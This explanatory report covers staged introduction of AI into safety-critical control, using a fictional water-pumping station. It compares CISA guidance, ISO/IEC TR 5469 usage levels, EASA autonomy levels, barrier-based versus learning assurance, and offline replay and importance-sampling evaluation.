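# Introducing AI into safety-critical control in stages without weakening resilience

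## Safety-critical control, resilience, and how adding AI can weaken it

Safety-critical control is the control of physical processes whose failure can injure people or cause serious damage. Power grids, chemical plants, aircraft and waterworks depend on it. Nearly all of them are now cyber-physical systems, in which physical processes depend on computers for sensing, control or coordination. Their designers assume that parts will break, so they add spare pumps, backup sensors and manual controls to keep the service running.

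Owners of such systems are now adding AI to them, mainly to save money and run the plant more efficiently. AI here means components that learn from data, such as a model that predicts when a generator will fail, a controller that learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward (reinforcement learning), or an agent built on a large language model. Such a component can improve the daily running of a plant and still make it less able to cope with disruptions. Adding AI in stages, each with a fixed limit on what it may do, gives the owner a chance to notice a loss of resilience while it is still easy to undo.

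As an example, a fictional pumping station lifts treated water into a town reservoir with a surface area of 1,000 square metres. The water level is normally 3.0 m. The lowest safe level is 2.0 m, below which the station can no longer guarantee pressure at taps and fire hydrants. Conventional controllers run the main pump, and there is a standby pump. A vendor proposes an AI that would set the pump speeds and save energy.

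The metre of water between the two levels amounts to 1,000 cubic metres. If the town draws 100 cubic metres an hour more than the station delivers, the level falls by 10 cm an hour, and the staff have ten hours to correct the shortfall.

### The control loop and the layers above it

Any such plant has a control loop at its lowest level. A sensor measures the water level. A controller compares the reading with a target, the setpoint of 3.0 m, and calculates a correction. An actuator, here the drive that sets the pump's speed, applies the correction to the process, which is the water. The sensor then takes a new reading and the cycle repeats.

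Controllers typically run through this cycle 1 to 500 times a second, according to *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, a paper Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues sent to the US government when it asked for ideas on resilience. That is ten to a hundred times faster than the machinery moves. Heavy things respond slowly, and a large tanker takes minutes to change direction. The gap matters for AI because a slow process leaves time to catch a bad command. That time can be hours for a reservoir but is almost zero for a drone in a gust of wind.

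People and computers at higher levels supervise the loop. Engineers often describe them with the Purdue Model, which sorts a plant's equipment into levels from field devices up to the business network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI is already used or soon could be. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote this guidance with eight partner agencies from seven countries.

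| Level | What sits there | At the pumping station | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, pump drives | Source of training data |
| 1 | Local controllers | The unit that calculates pump speed | Spotting local anomalies, balancing loads, holding a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, operator screens | Control-room display and alarms | Early warning of equipment faults |
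| 3 | Site-wide supervision, data archives | Records of level, flow and energy use | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Billing, budgets, long-range planning | Improving workflows, analysing plant and office data together |

In most of these uses, the AI monitors or advises. The AI proposed for the pumping station would go further by calculating pump speeds, which is a level 1 task. CISA expects predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants.

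A separate safety system has its own sensors and simple logic, and its only function is to shut the process down when a reading crosses a limit. At the station, it might cut power to the pump when the pressure could burst the main. Standards grade such functions by safety integrity level, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, and a higher level requires more redundancy and stricter testing. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives traffic lights as a possible SIL 1 case and the electronic flight controls of an aircraft as SIL 4. Because the safety system is separate, an error in the ordinary controller, or in an AI that replaces it, cannot also disable the shutdown. But a shutdown protects only against the hazard its designers had in mind, and stopping the pump to protect the main also causes the reservoir to begin emptying.

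### Safety, reliability and resilience

That last case shows the difference between safety, reliability and resilience, which people often treat as the same thing. The National Academies define risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe when its risk is below what society tolerates. Reliability is narrower and refers to how seldom a component fails to do its job. Resilience is a system's ability to withstand a disturbance, keep essential service going, recover and adapt.

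A system can be safe without being resilient. In January 2023 the computer system that sends safety alerts to American pilots failed. Pilots may not take off without the alerts, so the failure delayed about 9,000 flights. Safety held in the sense that aircraft without alerts stayed on the ground, but the aviation authority had no second way to deliver the information. *Strategy for Cyber-Physical Resilience* (2024), a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes the case.

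PCAST also observes that after a serious failure, engineers usually strengthen the part that failed. People then trust that part more and make more things depend on it, so the next failure does more harm than the last. An excellent record can lead people to trust and depend on an AI in the same way.

Engineers represent resilience as a curve of service level over time. For the pumping station, the service level could be the share of the town's demand met at proper pressure. The curve is flat at full service before the disturbance, drops when the trouble reaches customers, stays low while the staff look for the cause, and climbs as they repair it. It may settle at the old level or somewhat below. The area between full service and the curve is the resilience loss, so a shallow dip that lasts for days can cause as much loss as a deep one that lasts an hour. Stored water delays the drop. If the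 pump stops, the curve stays flat until the water level reaches 2.0 m.

Common performance figures can miss resilience completely. A pump that fails every 100 hours and takes one hour to restart is available about 99% of the time, and so is one that fails every 10,000 hours and takes 100 hours to repair. With the standby out of action and a shortfall of 100 cubic metres an hour, each failure of the first pump lowers the reservoir by 10 cm, which nobody in town notices. A failure of the second uses up the whole safety margin in ten hours and leaves the level below the safe mark for the other 90. PCAST argues that in complex systems it is often better to shorten repairs than to make failures rarer. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, responding to the same government request in *Request for Information on the National Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience Plan* (2024), says that current metrics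 mostly capture reliability and robustness and suit resilience poorly.

A better target limits both how far service falls and how long it stays down. PCAST's example is a rule that no more than 50,000 people may go without a service such as water for more than seven days. Full service need not return at once. *Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the aim as "just good enough" recovery, which keeps the safety-critical functions available. It also stresses that resilience is a property of the whole system, including its people. Testing the AI alone therefore cannot show whether the station has become more or less resilient.

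### How AI can improve the average day and worsen the bad one

The simplest way adding AI can weaken resilience is by reducing the operating margin. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, points out that optimising for cost, weight or power pushes a design towards the edge of what is feasible. The resulting system is "robust yet fragile", meaning that it copes well with the hazards its designers knew about but badly with new ones.

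At the pumping station, this can look harmless. Pumping takes slightly less energy when the reservoir level is lower, because the water doesn't have to be lifted as far, so an AI scored only on energy will let the level fall. If it settles at 2.4 m, the electricity bill falls and no alarm sounds, but the reserve shrinks from 1,000 cubic metres to 400 and lasts four hours instead of ten. An engineer who foresees this can prevent it with one line of code. It is harder to protect margins that nobody wrote down because no one knew the plant relied on them.

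AI also tends to couple things that used to be separate. The old controller needed little more than a level gauge. An energy-saving AI may use electricity prices, a weather forecast and demand figures from the billing network, and a fault in any of these can now reach the pump. CISA lists cascading failure through tighter coupling among the risks. Such links can disrupt operations even without AI, as in the Colonial Pipeline shutdown of 2021. Ransomware struck the company's billing systems, but the pipeline itself still worked. Its operators did not understand well enough how the two were connected, and they halted 5,500 miles of pipe for four days, as PCAST recounts.

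AI can also fail in ways the staff have never seen. A conventional controller usually fails in familiar ways, such as freezing or tripping an alarm. A learned model can keep issuing plausible pump speeds after conditions no longer match its training data, perhaps because the town has a new housing estate or the main pump has a new impeller. CISA considers new failure states inevitable when operators add AI to an existing plant. It asks them to include these states in their safety and incident procedures, along with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI. It is most cautious about AI that acts directly on the process, where a problem can escalate before anyone notices.

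AI also slows diagnosis, which lengthens the low part of the resilience curve. A falling level used to mean a leak, a worn pump or a bad gauge. Now it might also mean that the AI has chosen a low speed for reasons nobody on shift can understand. CISA links this opacity to longer recovery times and considers it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use. False alarms from the AI make the problem worse by distracting operators.

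The usual last resort is to run the plant by hand, which requires people who still know how. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill, though the evidence for this needs separate treatment. Allen, Danks and colleagues (2024) suggest in *CCC's response to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Request* that planners treat operators as distinct components of the system, with redundancy in knowledge just as there is in pumps. A station where only one engineer can set the pumps by hand has a single point of failure, even if no equipment list shows it. PCAST proposes that organisations report how often they practise manual control. It also proposes stress tests in which staff run physical infrastructure by hand for at least 24 hours.

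A single station can look for these weaknesses on its own premises, but it knows much less about its supplier's other customers. According to CISA, some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. If fifty towns rent the same model from the same vendor, one bad update can disrupt fifty reservoirs in the same hour, and the neighbours who would normally lend a crew have their own emergency. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Redundancy is a poor defence against it because, as Mertoguno and colleagues explain, fault-tolerant designs cope with random faults but struggle when a cyber attack forces many parts to fail together. For example, a standby pump doesn't protect against a fault in the AI if the same AI sets its speed.

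CISA's warnings are expert judgement, and the guidance does not estimate how often the problems occur. The mechanisms are credible because most of them are old problems of automation, but their effect at a given plant is unknown until someone measures it. Tracking ordinary project targets will not reveal it. In CISA's own worked example, a fictional AI that predicts generator failures would count as a success if it cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15% and raised equipment effectiveness by 10%. All three figures could improve while the plant lost its ability to operate without the AI.

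### The argument that AI makes systems more resilient

Many people who work on resilience expect AI to help. PCAST calls it a "force multiplier" for sensing, withstanding and recovering from trouble, and urges government and industry to plan for its use. PCAST's examples come from computer security, such as protecting billions of people from malware and rogue websites, and have little to do with physical equipment such as pumps and valves.

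Bagchi and colleagues give a physical example, ALERTCalifornia, a network of more than 1,100 cameras with AI software that looks for wildfire smoke. In its first two months, in 2023, it correctly identified 77 fires before anyone had called the emergency number. In August 2024 it flagged a fire in San Diego County nine minutes before the first public report, and crews held that fire to 54 acres. This is good evidence that AI can speed up detection, although a full assessment would also need the number of false alarms and missed fires. Another advantage is that the AI controls nothing, so people can still see and report smoke if it fails, whereas the failure of an AI that has taken over setting pump speeds leaves a gap in control.

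Dietterich sees a similar role for AI in spotting anomalies and near misses before they turn into accidents. He considers the methods for detecting anomalies mature but warns that none can guarantee to catch everything new. Near misses are harder to detect. In his example, a self-driving car keeps the required two metres from a pedestrian only because the pedestrian jumps out of the way, and the car registers no problem. Similarly, if the level at the station stops falling at 2.05 m only because an operator happened to start the standby pump, the log shows no violation, and the AI's record doesn't reflect that it let the level sink.

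The counterclaim is strongest for AI that monitors, and it weakens as the AI takes over control, which is a reason to start with monitoring.

### From a missing national plan to a sequence of stages

PCAST's February 2024 report recommended a US national plan for research on resilience, covering AI both as a basis for new forms of resilience and as a tool for attackers. The task went to a committee under NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on networking and computing. NITRD's *Charge to the Fast-Track Action Committee on Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience* (2024) required a final draft by late June 2025.

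NITRD's *Request for Information on a National Plan for Cyber-Physical Systems Resilience* (2024) followed on 26 September, gave the public a month to comment, and promised the plan for 2025. It asked mostly about recovery and adaptation, because existing risk management may already cover the ability to withstand a shock. The threats it named included an adversary who uses AI to disrupt systems or deceive their operators, but not the possibility that owners might weaken their own plants by installing AI.

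The plan does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026, a year after the draft was due, NITRD's page of the 20 responses still did not mention a finished plan.

CISA's guidance of December 2025 partly fills the gap, though it is voluntary. It advises operators to test AI on dedicated equipment first, then on realistic systems outside production, and only then in the live plant. It also recommends that they limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and keep a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. It describes the amount of testing needed only as "sufficient".

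A staged introduction applies this advice in steps. The stages differ in where the AI runs and how much authority it has, meaning what it can change in the physical process without a person or another controller agreeing.

1. **Offline analysis:** the AI works on recorded or simulated data, such as last year's reservoir levels, and has no path to live control.
2. **Shadow running:** the AI receives live data and logs the pump speeds it would have chosen, while the existing controller runs the pumps.
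3. **Advisory use:** the AI recommends a speed and an operator decides whether to set it.
4. **Bounded control:** the AI sets the speed itself, within limits that a separate mechanism enforces.

A stage gate is the evidence that the owner requires before the AI moves from one stage to the next. Rollback means returning to an earlier stage or to running without AI. It works only if the old controller still runs and someone at the station still knows how to use it.

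## Which functions AI is given first

The stages limit how much an AI may do, but the owner must also choose which job it does. At the pumping station, a vendor could offer AI for at least four jobs: forecasting pump maintenance, forecasting the town's water use, setting pump speeds, and shutting the pumps down in an emergency. The station can take each job through the stages separately, and there are good reasons never to start on the emergency shutdown.

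### Ranking the candidates

A designer can rank functions by how serious a wrong output would be, how much time there is to correct it, whether an independent protection remains when the AI is wrong, and whether the function can run without the AI.

| Function | Result of a wrong output | Time to correct it | Independent protection | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance forecast | A pump fails without warning, or staff replace a good one | Days to weeks | Standby pump | Service at fixed intervals |
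| Demand forecast | Staff pump too little before a busy day | Hours | Level gauge and operators | Last week's figures |
| Pump speeds | The reservoir drains, or pressure bursts the main | Hours for the level, seconds for the pressure | Automatic shutdown for the pressure, only people for the level | The old controller, if the station has kept it |
| Emergency shutdown | The main bursts | Seconds | None | A simple pressure switch |

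Maintenance forecasting is the natural first use. In CISA's worked example, the AI has to detect a failing generator 30 days ahead, and the listed risk is that staff replace equipment too early. False alarms also waste staff's attention. If a model raises a false alarm on one day in a hundred and the pump fails once every two years, staff will get about seven false alarms for each real failure and may stop reading them. CISA therefore asks operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults.

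How critical a demand forecast is depends on how it is used. If an operator uses it each morning to plan the day's pumping, a forecast that is too low leads to too little pumping, but the reservoir drains slowly and the level gauge shows the drop. If the forecast goes straight into an AI that sets the pump speeds, nobody checks it first, so it becomes as critical as the pump speeds. The same model can therefore be a sensible first project at one station and a poor one at another.

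AI is given control of pump speeds third because they carry two dangers that develop at different rates. The separate shutdown guards against a burst main, which happens quickly, but no automatic system guards against the reservoir slowly draining. Staff have time to catch that mistake if someone is watching the reservoir.

Emergency shutdown is the last candidate for AI by almost every criterion. AI would add little to it, because a pressure switch only compares the pressure with a set limit. CISA advises owners to check whether an established technology already meets their need before they consider AI, and for emergency shutdown one does.

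A scoring sheet that adds up points would hide this. The shutdown would score well on the last criterion, because a pressure switch could easily replace the AI, and those points would offset its low scores elsewhere. But a switch that hasn't been installed can't stop the main from bursting. Severe harm, no time to respond and no other protection should together rule out a function, whatever its other scores. Whether the function can run without the AI matters most after a failure, because it largely determines how long the service stays down.

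A short correction time is a good argument for automating a function, but not necessarily with AI, because many conventional controllers are fast enough. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match four kinds of human oversight to different tasks. They would have people approve each high-consequence action in advance, only supervise steady operation, and set goals and limits in a crisis. They accept full automation for balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, because people are too slow, provided that the design itself ensures safety.

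### Usage levels in ISO/IEC TR 5469

Standards bodies have begun to formalise this kind of ranking. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) sorts AI by its relation to the safety function, which is whatever brings the process to a safe state when a particular hazard arises. At the station, the pressure shutdown is a safety function.

| Usage level | Relation to the safety function | Possible case at the pumping station |
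|---|---|---|
| A1 | AI is in the safety system and can make its decisions automatically | AI decides when to cut power to the pump |
| A2 | AI is in the safety system but cannot make its decisions | AI checks the health of the shutdown's pressure sensor |
| B1 | Engineers use AI only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically | AI helps to write the shutdown logic |
| B2 | Engineers use AI only during development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically | AI helps to write a sensor diagnostic |
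| C | AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | AI sets the pump speeds |
| D | AI is outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | AI forecasts maintenance from a copy of the data |

Pump speeds belong at level C because they affect how often the pressure reaches the limit and the safety system has to act. Engineers call this frequency the demand rate, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI that raises or lowers it.

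The scheme also sorts the technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. A simple linear model whose parameters an engineer has set by hand might qualify. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing and verification, to close the gaps those standards leave. Class III had no known sufficient methods when the report came out. Deep neural networks are likely to fall into Class II or III.

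The requirements depend on both scales. At levels A1 to C, the model must finish learning before it enters service, Class II technology must meet extra requirements, and there is no known way to make the risk of Class III technology acceptable. At level D, existing methods are enough for every class, and the model may keep learning while it runs. A developer with a large neural network therefore has a strong incentive to argue that the AI belongs at level D.

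An example from shipping shows how hard it can be to decide between C and D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a forecaster for ships that take on compressed hydrogen. If hydrogen leaks, one model estimates the size of the leak from early sensor readings, and a second predicts how the gas will spread, with a margin of uncertainty. The AI takes seconds instead of the hours a conventional fluid simulation would take, so operators can act before the gas reaches its lower flammability limit, about 4% in air. At that limit, an independent system with conventional logic stops the transfer.

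Flehmig and colleagues assign the forecaster to level D because it plays no part in that shutdown. This is debatable, because the forecaster is meant to help operators avoid an emergency shutdown. If it works, it lowers the demand rate, which is the standard example of level C. In their design, the forecaster and the shutdown also use the same sensors, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong data. The forecaster is still a prudent early use of AI, since the shutdown remains in place if a forecast is wrong. But the team tested it on recorded releases in an open-ended channel, not in a ship, and its average error in predicting concentration was nearly twice the precision of the sensors.

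TR 5469 is guidance, and it notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. Its successor, TS 22440, sets requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, says part 1 sets requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions around AI, and for AI as a development tool. Part 2 gives guidance on the same subjects, according to *Artificial intelligence* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 contains examples. The comment period on its committee draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October Flehmig and colleagues still described the new standard as under development.

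### EASA's levels of AI application

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, classifies AI by how work is divided between the AI and people. Its March 2024 concept paper sets out levels 1 to 3, each split in two. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a level 0 for AI that has no link to any decision.

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the person does |
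|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with the AI |
| 1A | Adds to what the person can perceive or know | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps to choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Carries out tasks that the person has allotted to it | Directs, oversees and can override |
| 2B | Works jointly with the person and can adjust the division of tasks | Directs, oversees and can override |
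| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing |

At level 1 the person carries out every action, even those the AI suggests. At level 2 the AI can select and carry out actions by itself, but the person can override it at any time and remains accountable. At level 3 the person gives up that authority, and EASA acknowledges that this will require new thinking about accountability.

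These levels correspond roughly to the advisory and bounded-control stages, and EASA based them on the industry's plans to start with assistance and move towards autonomy. They do not measure how much harm a failure could do. Aviation has separate scales for that, which set how rigorously developers must work. For aircraft systems, A is the strictest grade. In the 2024 paper, EASA said it would at first accept no AI component containing items at grades A or B if the AI had learned from labelled examples. For AI that finds patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only grade D, which is near the bottom of the scale. It also ruled out lowering the grade of anything inside an AI component.

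The ISO/IEC and EASA scales can rate the same AI differently. An AI that runs the pumps overnight in an empty station would be at EASA level 3, near the top of that scale, but only at ISO/IEC usage level C. An AI that reports on the health of the shutdown's pressure sensor to a technician would be at EASA level 1 but at usage level A2. A designer needs both scales, because the ISO/IEC usage level shows how close the AI is to the safety function and the EASA level shows whether a person still decides. Neither shows whether the plant could run without the AI, so the owner has to assess that separately.

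So far EASA seems to favour AI that warns people. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway-overrun alerts as a likely first approval, followed by detection of other air traffic. Both leave the flying to the pilot. Draft rules from November 2025 similarly allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In June 2026 EASA put a third version of its concept paper out for comment. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, which a vendor might use to train a pump controller.

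### What CISA advises

The December 2025 guidance by CISA and its partner agencies covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in any industrial plant. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the plant, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. Its table of AI uses by control layer is the closest it comes to a scale of levels.

That table lists established and potential uses without endorsing them. The main exception to monitoring and advice is at level 1, where small pre-trained models on local controllers may balance loads or hold a known safe state without human approval. Elsewhere, however, CISA tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. It does not forbid such control or specify which functions would be acceptable.

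CISA treats passive and active AI differently. When the AI only makes recommendations, CISA suggests putting them through the plant's existing process for approving changes. An engineer would then review an AI's proposal to service a pump like any other proposal. When the AI changes the control logic itself, operators should create points at which a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a second sensor or a change in the plant's state can trigger this. At the pumping station, the AI might adjust speeds freely while the reservoir stays above 2.8 m but need an operator's approval to let it fall further, which would have prevented the slow drop to 2.4 m.

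CISA is firmer about language models. It says they almost certainly should not make safety decisions, because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent false but plausible information. It also notes that developers usually build randomness into a language model's answers, so the same question may get different replies. Operators can often reduce that randomness, but they have no similar way to rule out an invented sensor reading. At the station, a language model could reasonably summarise ten years of repair records, but it should not decide whether the staff may restart a pump after a pressure shutdown.

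The warning refers to "AI such as LLMs", which could include other kinds of AI. If it does, it is hard to reconcile with the small models on local controllers that hold a safe state. Read narrowly, the warning might still allow those models when an independent safety system backs them up, but the guidance does not say so explicitly.

Sometimes the vendor effectively chooses the function by supplying a device with AI built in. CISA recommends contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and to warn customers if they learn that the AI can give improper advice. It says operators should ask whether the product works without a constant internet connection, and should be able to turn AI features off. For data analysis, CISA prefers designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI permanent inbound access. It also wants operators to set performance thresholds below which the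 plant returns to conventional control, but it proposes no figures.

The guidance is weakest on how to prove that an AI is safe enough. CISA concedes that international AI standards mostly suit office computing, and the three standards it outlines all deal with cybersecurity. An owner deciding whether a pump controller is acceptable will get a sensible list of precautions from the guidance, but will still need something like TR 5469 to classify the risk.

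### Which texts bind and which advise

CISA's guidance and TR 5469 are voluntary. EASA's concept papers are also guidance, but EASA already applies them to individual certification projects through special conditions, which applicants must meet. EASA's proposed rules will become binding only after adoption.

Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties of owners and suppliers include documenting the system, making it robust, monitoring it and reporting incidents. The Act allows fully automated operation, but people must be able to oversee the system, where appropriate with built-in limits that it cannot override. These obligations take effect in phases. The operator of a pumping station in Europe would have to establish whether its speed controller counts as a safety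 component. A maintenance forecast is less likely to count as one.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance also includes an incremental approach among its principles. It distinguishes AI that has finished learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn. The roadmap is a plan, and aircraft makers' binding obligations still come from certification.

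In the United States, a mandatory reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation requires power grid operators to staff their real-time control desks with certified people. The standard favours tools that advise those people over tools that replace them, although it was not written for AI. Because it is mandatory, it has more force than CISA's advice on human involvement, but it is much narrower.

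In nuclear power, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's AI plan for 2023 to 2027 outlined a scale from no AI to full autonomy, with insight, collaboration and supervised operation in between. The scale helps the regulator prepare for applications and imposes no duties on plants. In a 2024 joint paper, the American, Canadian and British nuclear regulators considered both the AI's autonomy and the consequences of its failure. These documents predate CISA's guidance, so they may not reflect the regulators' positions at the end of 2026.

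CISA is more specific about language models than any of these, but unlike the aviation and nuclear regulators, it cannot withhold approval until an applicant produces evidence. A water utility not covered by the AI Act may have no AI-specific rules to follow, in which case its own ranking of functions matters more.

### Whether to assure the AI or the barrier around it

If the station has worked through its forecasts and now wants AI to set the pump speeds, it can try to show that the AI is trustworthy. Or it can leave the AI unproven and show that a separate barrier will prevent harm whatever the AI does. Engineers call the evidence and argument behind such a claim "assurance".

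Winther and Fredriksen (2025) argue in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* that owners should leave the safety barrier to conventional equipment, since they usually want AI for reasons other than safety. This avoids having to show that the AI is safe enough. Testing alone cannot establish the very low failure rates that safety-critical software needs, as researchers showed in the early 1990s. More evidence would have to come from inside the AI, but nobody can practically verify a deep neural network with a large number of parameters. Developers could choose a simpler model or restrict what it learns, but they would lose some of the performance that made AI attractive.

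The proposal covers two kinds of plant. The first already has an independent safety function. The owner adds the AI, keeps the old controller, and installs a monitor that selects which of the two controls the plant. The owner must show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the safety function, so that if the AI misbehaves, the result is an interruption rather than an accident.

In the second kind of plant, safety depends on the controller itself. The owner must then prove that the monitor will detect trouble and hand over to the old controller before the process becomes unsafe, that the old controller can still avoid the unsafe state when it takes over, and that neither the AI nor the monitor can cause the old controller to fail. Winther and Fredriksen consider this workable for many processes, but only those that change slowly enough for the handover to happen in time.

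The pumping station is both kinds of plant. The pressure shutdown is an independent safety function, so the first argument covers a burst main. No such function protects the water level, so the owner has to prove the three claims for level control. With a shortfall of 100 cubic metres an hour, a monitor that hands over control at 2.5 m leaves five hours before the level reaches 2.0 m, which makes a reservoir close to ideal for this approach.

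EASA argues for examining the AI. It has developed "learning assurance", a set of planned checks intended to find and correct errors in the learning process. Developers have to show that their data are correct and represent the conditions the AI will meet, that the model performs adequately on data it has not seen, and that it remains stable under all foreseeable conditions. EASA wants them to open the black box "as much as practicable". It accepts that some uncertainty will remain and asks for separate measures to deal with it, so it does not reject barriers, though it would object to relying on a barrier alone.

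Like the pressure shutdown, any such barrier covers only the hazards its designers foresaw. Some tasks have no simple barrier. Winther and Fredriksen suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable buried in the road, and avoid collisions with radar or laser sensors and simple rules. The cable would work technically, but someone would have to bury it under every road. They acknowledge that AI may be the only realistic option for autonomous driving, in which case the barrier may need AI too.

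Demand rate, or how often a safety function has to act, is a more general difficulty. Suppose the pressure shutdown fails once in every 1,000 times it has to act. With the old controller, the pressure reaches the limit once in ten years, so an unprotected overpressure occurs about once in 10,000 years. If the AI drives the pressure to the limit every month, an unprotected overpressure occurs about once in 83 years, even though the shutdown is unchanged. Winther and Fredriksen's monitor should prevent this by returning control to the old controller before the shutdown has to act. But the low risk then depends partly on the monitor, so the owner needs good evidence that it works.

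The two sides are closer than this suggests. EASA told the 2026 conference that assurance effort should match how much people rely on the AI. A tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Usage level D in TR 5469 follows similar logic. Winther and Fredriksen accept that an AI which performs a safety function itself would need the full proof, so they would keep AI out of the emergency shutdown whenever conventional equipment can do the job.

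For a function such as controlling pump speeds, the barrier argument is the stronger one on safety, because an owner can test a monitor and an old controller much more thoroughly than a neural network. It is weaker on resilience, because a barrier that safely stopped the pump every week would still run the reservoir down. Winther and Fredriksen treat frequent interruptions as a reliability problem, which they rightly consider preferable to a safety problem. But even with a proven barrier, the station needs evidence about how often the AI will trigger it.

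## Testing AI on recorded and live data before it can act

The pumping station can collect its first evidence about the AI before letting it control any pumps. It can test the AI on years of records, then have it follow live readings while the old controller runs the pumps. Both stages are cheap and carry almost no physical risk. But they mostly test the AI's choices in situations that the old controller created, which limits what a good result can prove.

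### Getting the data out

The surest way to keep the AI from controlling the live plant is a link that can carry data only from the plant to the AI. A data diode does this with an optical fibre that has a transmitter at the plant's end and only a receiver at the AI's end. Someone who breaks into the AI's computer can't send a command back through the fibre, because that end has no transmitter. A firewall is weaker protection because it depends on software that staff can misconfigure.

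For data that must reach business networks, CISA recommends one-way transfer and audited "staging buffers", servers between the plant and business networks where the data waits and staff can check what is leaving. In its generator example, gathering the data may use no more than 80% of the network's bandwidth, because heavy copying could delay messages the plant needs to run.

One-way links make the records slightly worse because the receiver can't request a lost message again, and gaps go unnoticed unless the sender numbers its messages. To save space, many plant archives store a new reading only when it differs from the last by more than a set amount, so they lose small, fast changes. Gaps are most likely during disturbances, when alarms crowd the network, and those hours provide most of the evidence about resilience. Before using an archive, engineers should check it against the logbook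 for a few past incidents.

### Replaying past operation

In a replay, engineers feed the records to the AI in order, log what it would have done at each moment, and compare this with what the old controller did and what happened next. The AI may receive only the data that was available at the time. Suppose a technician found a faulty level gauge and corrected the archived levels. If the replay uses the corrected levels, the AI will appear to cope with a faulty gauge even though it never received the faulty readings.

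Replaying recorded data is a fair test of a forecasting model. A town's water use last August didn't depend on what the model would have predicted, so engineers can compare the predictions with the record. They can test fault detection the same way if the record of faults is accurate.

A controller is harder to test on recorded data because its choices change what happens next. Suppose the old controller held a reservoir at 3.0 m through one night and the following morning, while the AI would have delivered 40 cubic metres an hour less. The level would have been 4 cm lower after one hour and 60 cm lower after fifteen, leaving it at 2.4 m. In the replay, however, the AI receives the recorded level of 3.0 m every hour, so the test never shows how it would respond to the lower level its own choices would have caused. An engineer who compares the choices one at a time would see fifteen small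 differences but not the 60 cm drop they add up to.

### Estimating a new controller's performance from old logs

If the old controller sometimes varied its choices, statistics can partly solve this problem. Importance sampling takes the occasions when the old controller happened to act as the AI would have, and gives them more weight. Suppose the logs contain *n* stretches of operation, each with *T* decisions and a score *R*, such as the energy saved minus a penalty for low water. The estimate of the AI's average score is

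$$\hat{V}_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}\right)R_i$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that a controller takes action *a* in state *s*. A stretch's weight is the product of the fractions for all its decisions, so a stretch that the AI would produce twice as often as the old controller counts double. The estimate is correct on average if the old controller sometimes took each action that the AI might take, and if the logged state includes everything that influenced the old controller's choice.

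Even then the method can fail, because the weights of successive decisions multiply. Suppose the station's controller sets the pump to low or high speed once an hour. The AI picks low speed with probability 0.9, and the old controller picked it with probability 0.1. Each hour of low speed in the logs has a weight of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, so five such hours in a row have a weight of 9⁵ = 59,049. The AI would run the pump at low speed for all five hours in 59% of five-hour stretches, but the old controller did so in only one in 100,000. A year has 1,752 such stretches, so the logs would contain one example about every 57 years.

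Without that example, the estimate omits most of what the AI would do. If a year's logs happen to contain one, the estimate is about 34 times that stretch's score, and the rest of the year barely affects it. Analysts can steady the result by capping the weights or by dividing by their sum instead of by *n*, but both methods introduce bias and neither adds information about the missing stretches. They can also check the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If it is close to 1, the result depends mainly on a single stretch.

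Most conventional controllers are deterministic, so the same readings always lead to the same pump speed. Their logs therefore don't show what happens when a different speed is chosen for the same readings, and reweighting the logged outcomes cannot estimate the effects of untried actions.

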